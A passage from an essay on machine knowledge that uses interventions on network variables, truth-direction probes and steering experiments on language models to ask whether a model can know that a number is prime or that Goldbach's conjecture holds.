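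The difficulty is deciding when two beliefs come from the same method. Tom takes his temperature with a thermometer picked at random from a box. It correctly reads 38.2 °C, but all the others in the box are broken. The method "use this thermometer" could not easily have misled him, but "use a thermometer from this box" easily could have, and according to the paper this second verdict is the right one. The paper proposes considering only intellectually virtuous methods and only beliefs within the subject the person is investigating. Bernecker, however, thinks a method's safety across a range of beliefs is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge.

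Tom's case suggests that we should distinguish the network's knowledge from its user's. Suppose someone trains a hundred networks to recognise primes, and only one works. That network meets the definition regardless of the other ninety-nine. A person who picks it at random and believes its answers is in Tom's position.

Interventions can also help us decide whether two answers come from the same method. Suppose a network looks up primes below 100 in a table and, for larger numbers, tests whether 2ⁿ − 2 is divisible by n. It wrongly classifies 341 as prime. Whether this error should count against its answer for 17 depends on whether it used the same method for both, which we can't determine from its outputs alone. If we overwrite the variable that stores the result of the divisibility test, the answer for 341 changes but the answer for 17 does not. The mistake therefore comes from a method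 that the network did not use for 17.

Interventions seem most useful to a theory of knowledge as a way to tell apart the methods that produce beliefs. Philosophers who judge beliefs by their methods need to make this distinction, and for people they have to rely on descriptions such as "by looking" or "with a calculator". For a network, researchers can intervene to find out which steps an answer depended on. They still have to choose how finely to divide those steps, so the choice of variables matters here as well.

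### A statement with no opposite case

To test whether a program knows that 17 is prime, we can compare its run on 17 with its run on 18. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is either true or false regardless of the program's input, so we can't compare a run where it is true with one where it is false.

Suppose a language model outputs "the conjecture is true", and an activation that seems to record this has the value 3.7 whenever the subject comes up. The activation can't show tracking, because the conjecture's truth value never varies. We also can't test control by copying in the value that means "false", because we have no run that shows what that value is. We could overwrite 3.7 with −3.7 or 0, but if the model then output "the conjecture is false", we might have changed what it recorded about the conjecture, or we might only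 have made the word "false" more likely.

We could also ask the model whether the conjecture is false, and it should answer "no". This checks that the model doesn't answer "yes" to everything, but the mathematical fact stays the same.

We can test for safety even here. The mathematician's coin could have landed tails whether or not the theorem was true. Similarly, if a model's answer about Goldbach's conjecture changes when we rephrase the question, move it to a different prompt or retrain the model from different random starting weights, the answer is unsafe. But a model that always answers "true" would pass this test, for the same reason that Sam's calculator passed for 131,071.

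One way to address this problem is to place Goldbach's conjecture in a family of questions that have different answers. "Is n the sum of two primes?" has the answer "yes" for 10, which is 3 + 7, and "no" for 11, because one of the primes would have to be 2 and the other would then be 9, which is not prime. Suppose a program checks the even numbers in order up to some limit and answers "false" if it finds an exception. We can take the value for "not a sum of two primes" from a run on 11 and write it into the check on 10. If the program then answers "false", it would respond correctly to a counterexample, but this does not tell us whether a finite search is a good enough reason to accept a statement about infinitely many numbers.

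A language model that has read about Goldbach's conjecture probably does not answer by checking numbers. For such a model, other conjectures might be a better family of alternatives. But if we choose only conjectures that turned out to be true, a model that accepts every famous conjecture will pass. If we include some that mathematicians refuted, such as one that George Pólya proposed about prime factors, the same model will fail. Goldbach's conjecture does not determine which family is right. The question "Is n prime?" avoided this problem because the program's input supplied the alternatives.

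### Borrowing the value for "false"

The other way out is to look for a general variable that records whether a statement is true. If a language model marks every statement in the same way, we can take the value for "false" from "every odd number is prime" and write it into a run about Goldbach's conjecture. Besides use, Herrmann and Levinstein list three standards that such a variable should meet, each to some degree:

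- Accuracy: it should usually be right about statements whose truth we know and which the model should know too.
- Coherence: its values should be logically consistent and should not change when we rephrase a statement.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects.

Borrowing a value from one run for use in another depends on uniformity, meaning that the model represents truth the same way across subjects. If a model represents truth about numbers along one direction in its activations and truth about cities along another, a value from "Paris is in Germany" will not mean "false" in a run about primes. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from earlier work, where the truth direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because researchers who had to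 find a new variable for every subject could not use these variables to learn what a model believes in unfamiliar areas.

Recent experiments test such variables by steering along a direction that separates the activations for correct and incorrect material. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 200 questions to find a direction and 617 others to test it. In Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest steering one way to the strongest the other way changed the result by 9.1 percentage points (p < 0.001). A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a perpendicular one by −0.3, and neither change was statistically significant. In all six models tested, the learned direction had a larger effect than the control directions by at least 4 points.

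So the direction affects the answers, and the controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary change of the same size to the activations would have the same effect. But the effect is much weaker than that of Divisor in the primality program, where switching the variable always reverses the answer. A net change of 9 points could occur even if most answers stayed the same.

Other work uses measures that come closer to control or rule out general disruption. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) counts how often a push makes a model switch its label for a statement between "true" and "false". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the change in the log-probability of correct words with the change for random words. If a push raised the log-probability of correct words by 0.5 and that of random words by 0.4, only the difference of 0.1 would count as an effect on the truth of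 the answer. For problems that require a chain of reasoning, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) measures effects immediately after the push and again at the end of the chain. Mathematical answers need both measurements because a model could make an error at one step and correct it later.

The evidence suggests that one direction may not work for every subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a general direction, shared by many domains, from directions specific to single domains. Steering with most of the domain-specific directions made the model more truthful, with a small average gain of 0.05 on the paper's measure, but steering with the general direction made it less truthful. The domain-specific direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, reduced truthfulness even more.

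The paper suggests that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that changing the model's behaviour seems to require domain-specific directions. In terms of the definition, the general direction tracks truth, but the model may not use it as we would expect. A researcher who wants to insert a value for "false" while the model processes Goldbach's conjecture should therefore take that value from other mathematical statements, and first check that it reverses the model's answer on statements such as "17 is prime".

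Even a variable that passed all these tests might not record truth. Researchers have to find and check it using statements whose truth they already know, and on these statements truth coincides with other properties, such as two that Herrmann and Levinstein mention, being easy to verify online and being accepted by scientists. In earlier work, they tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but whose accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the statements included negations. Researchers can easily add negations to a dataset, but it is much harder to separate truth from expert opinion.

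For settled theorems, "true" and "accepted by mathematicians" almost always agree. For Goldbach's conjecture, a model that recorded expert opinion would store "true" if most mathematicians expected a proof, whether or not one existed. Swapping in the value for "false" would not reveal whether the model had stored opinion or truth, because it would use either in the same way. The best test would be to give a model conjectures that experts widely believed but that were refuted after the model was trained. As with 341, the variable tracks a property that agrees with the right one on nearly all the available cases.

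Coherence is easier to test, because it doesn't require knowing which statements are true. We can't find out whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should accept that it is either even or odd. It should not accept both Goldbach's conjecture and the claim that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. If we overwrite the variable for the conjecture with "false", the model's output for the second claim should change to "true".

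A weaker version of the conjecture provides a more demanding test. It requires only that the two numbers each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, so 8 is allowed because it is 2 × 2 × 2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved this version, as the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in September 2026. Every prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture implies the weaker version. If a model reasons correctly from one to the other, it should reject Goldbach's conjecture when we write "false" for the weaker version, but still accept the weaker version when we write "false" for Goldbach's conjecture, because the weaker version has its own proof.

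These predictions specify what it would mean for the other answers to "change to match", but only for consequences that somebody has worked out. Suppose we write "false" for Goldbach's conjecture and then ask the model how the primes are distributed among very large numbers. If the conjecture is true, no mathematical result determines how that answer should change, so we still don't know what else should change when we suppose something impossible.
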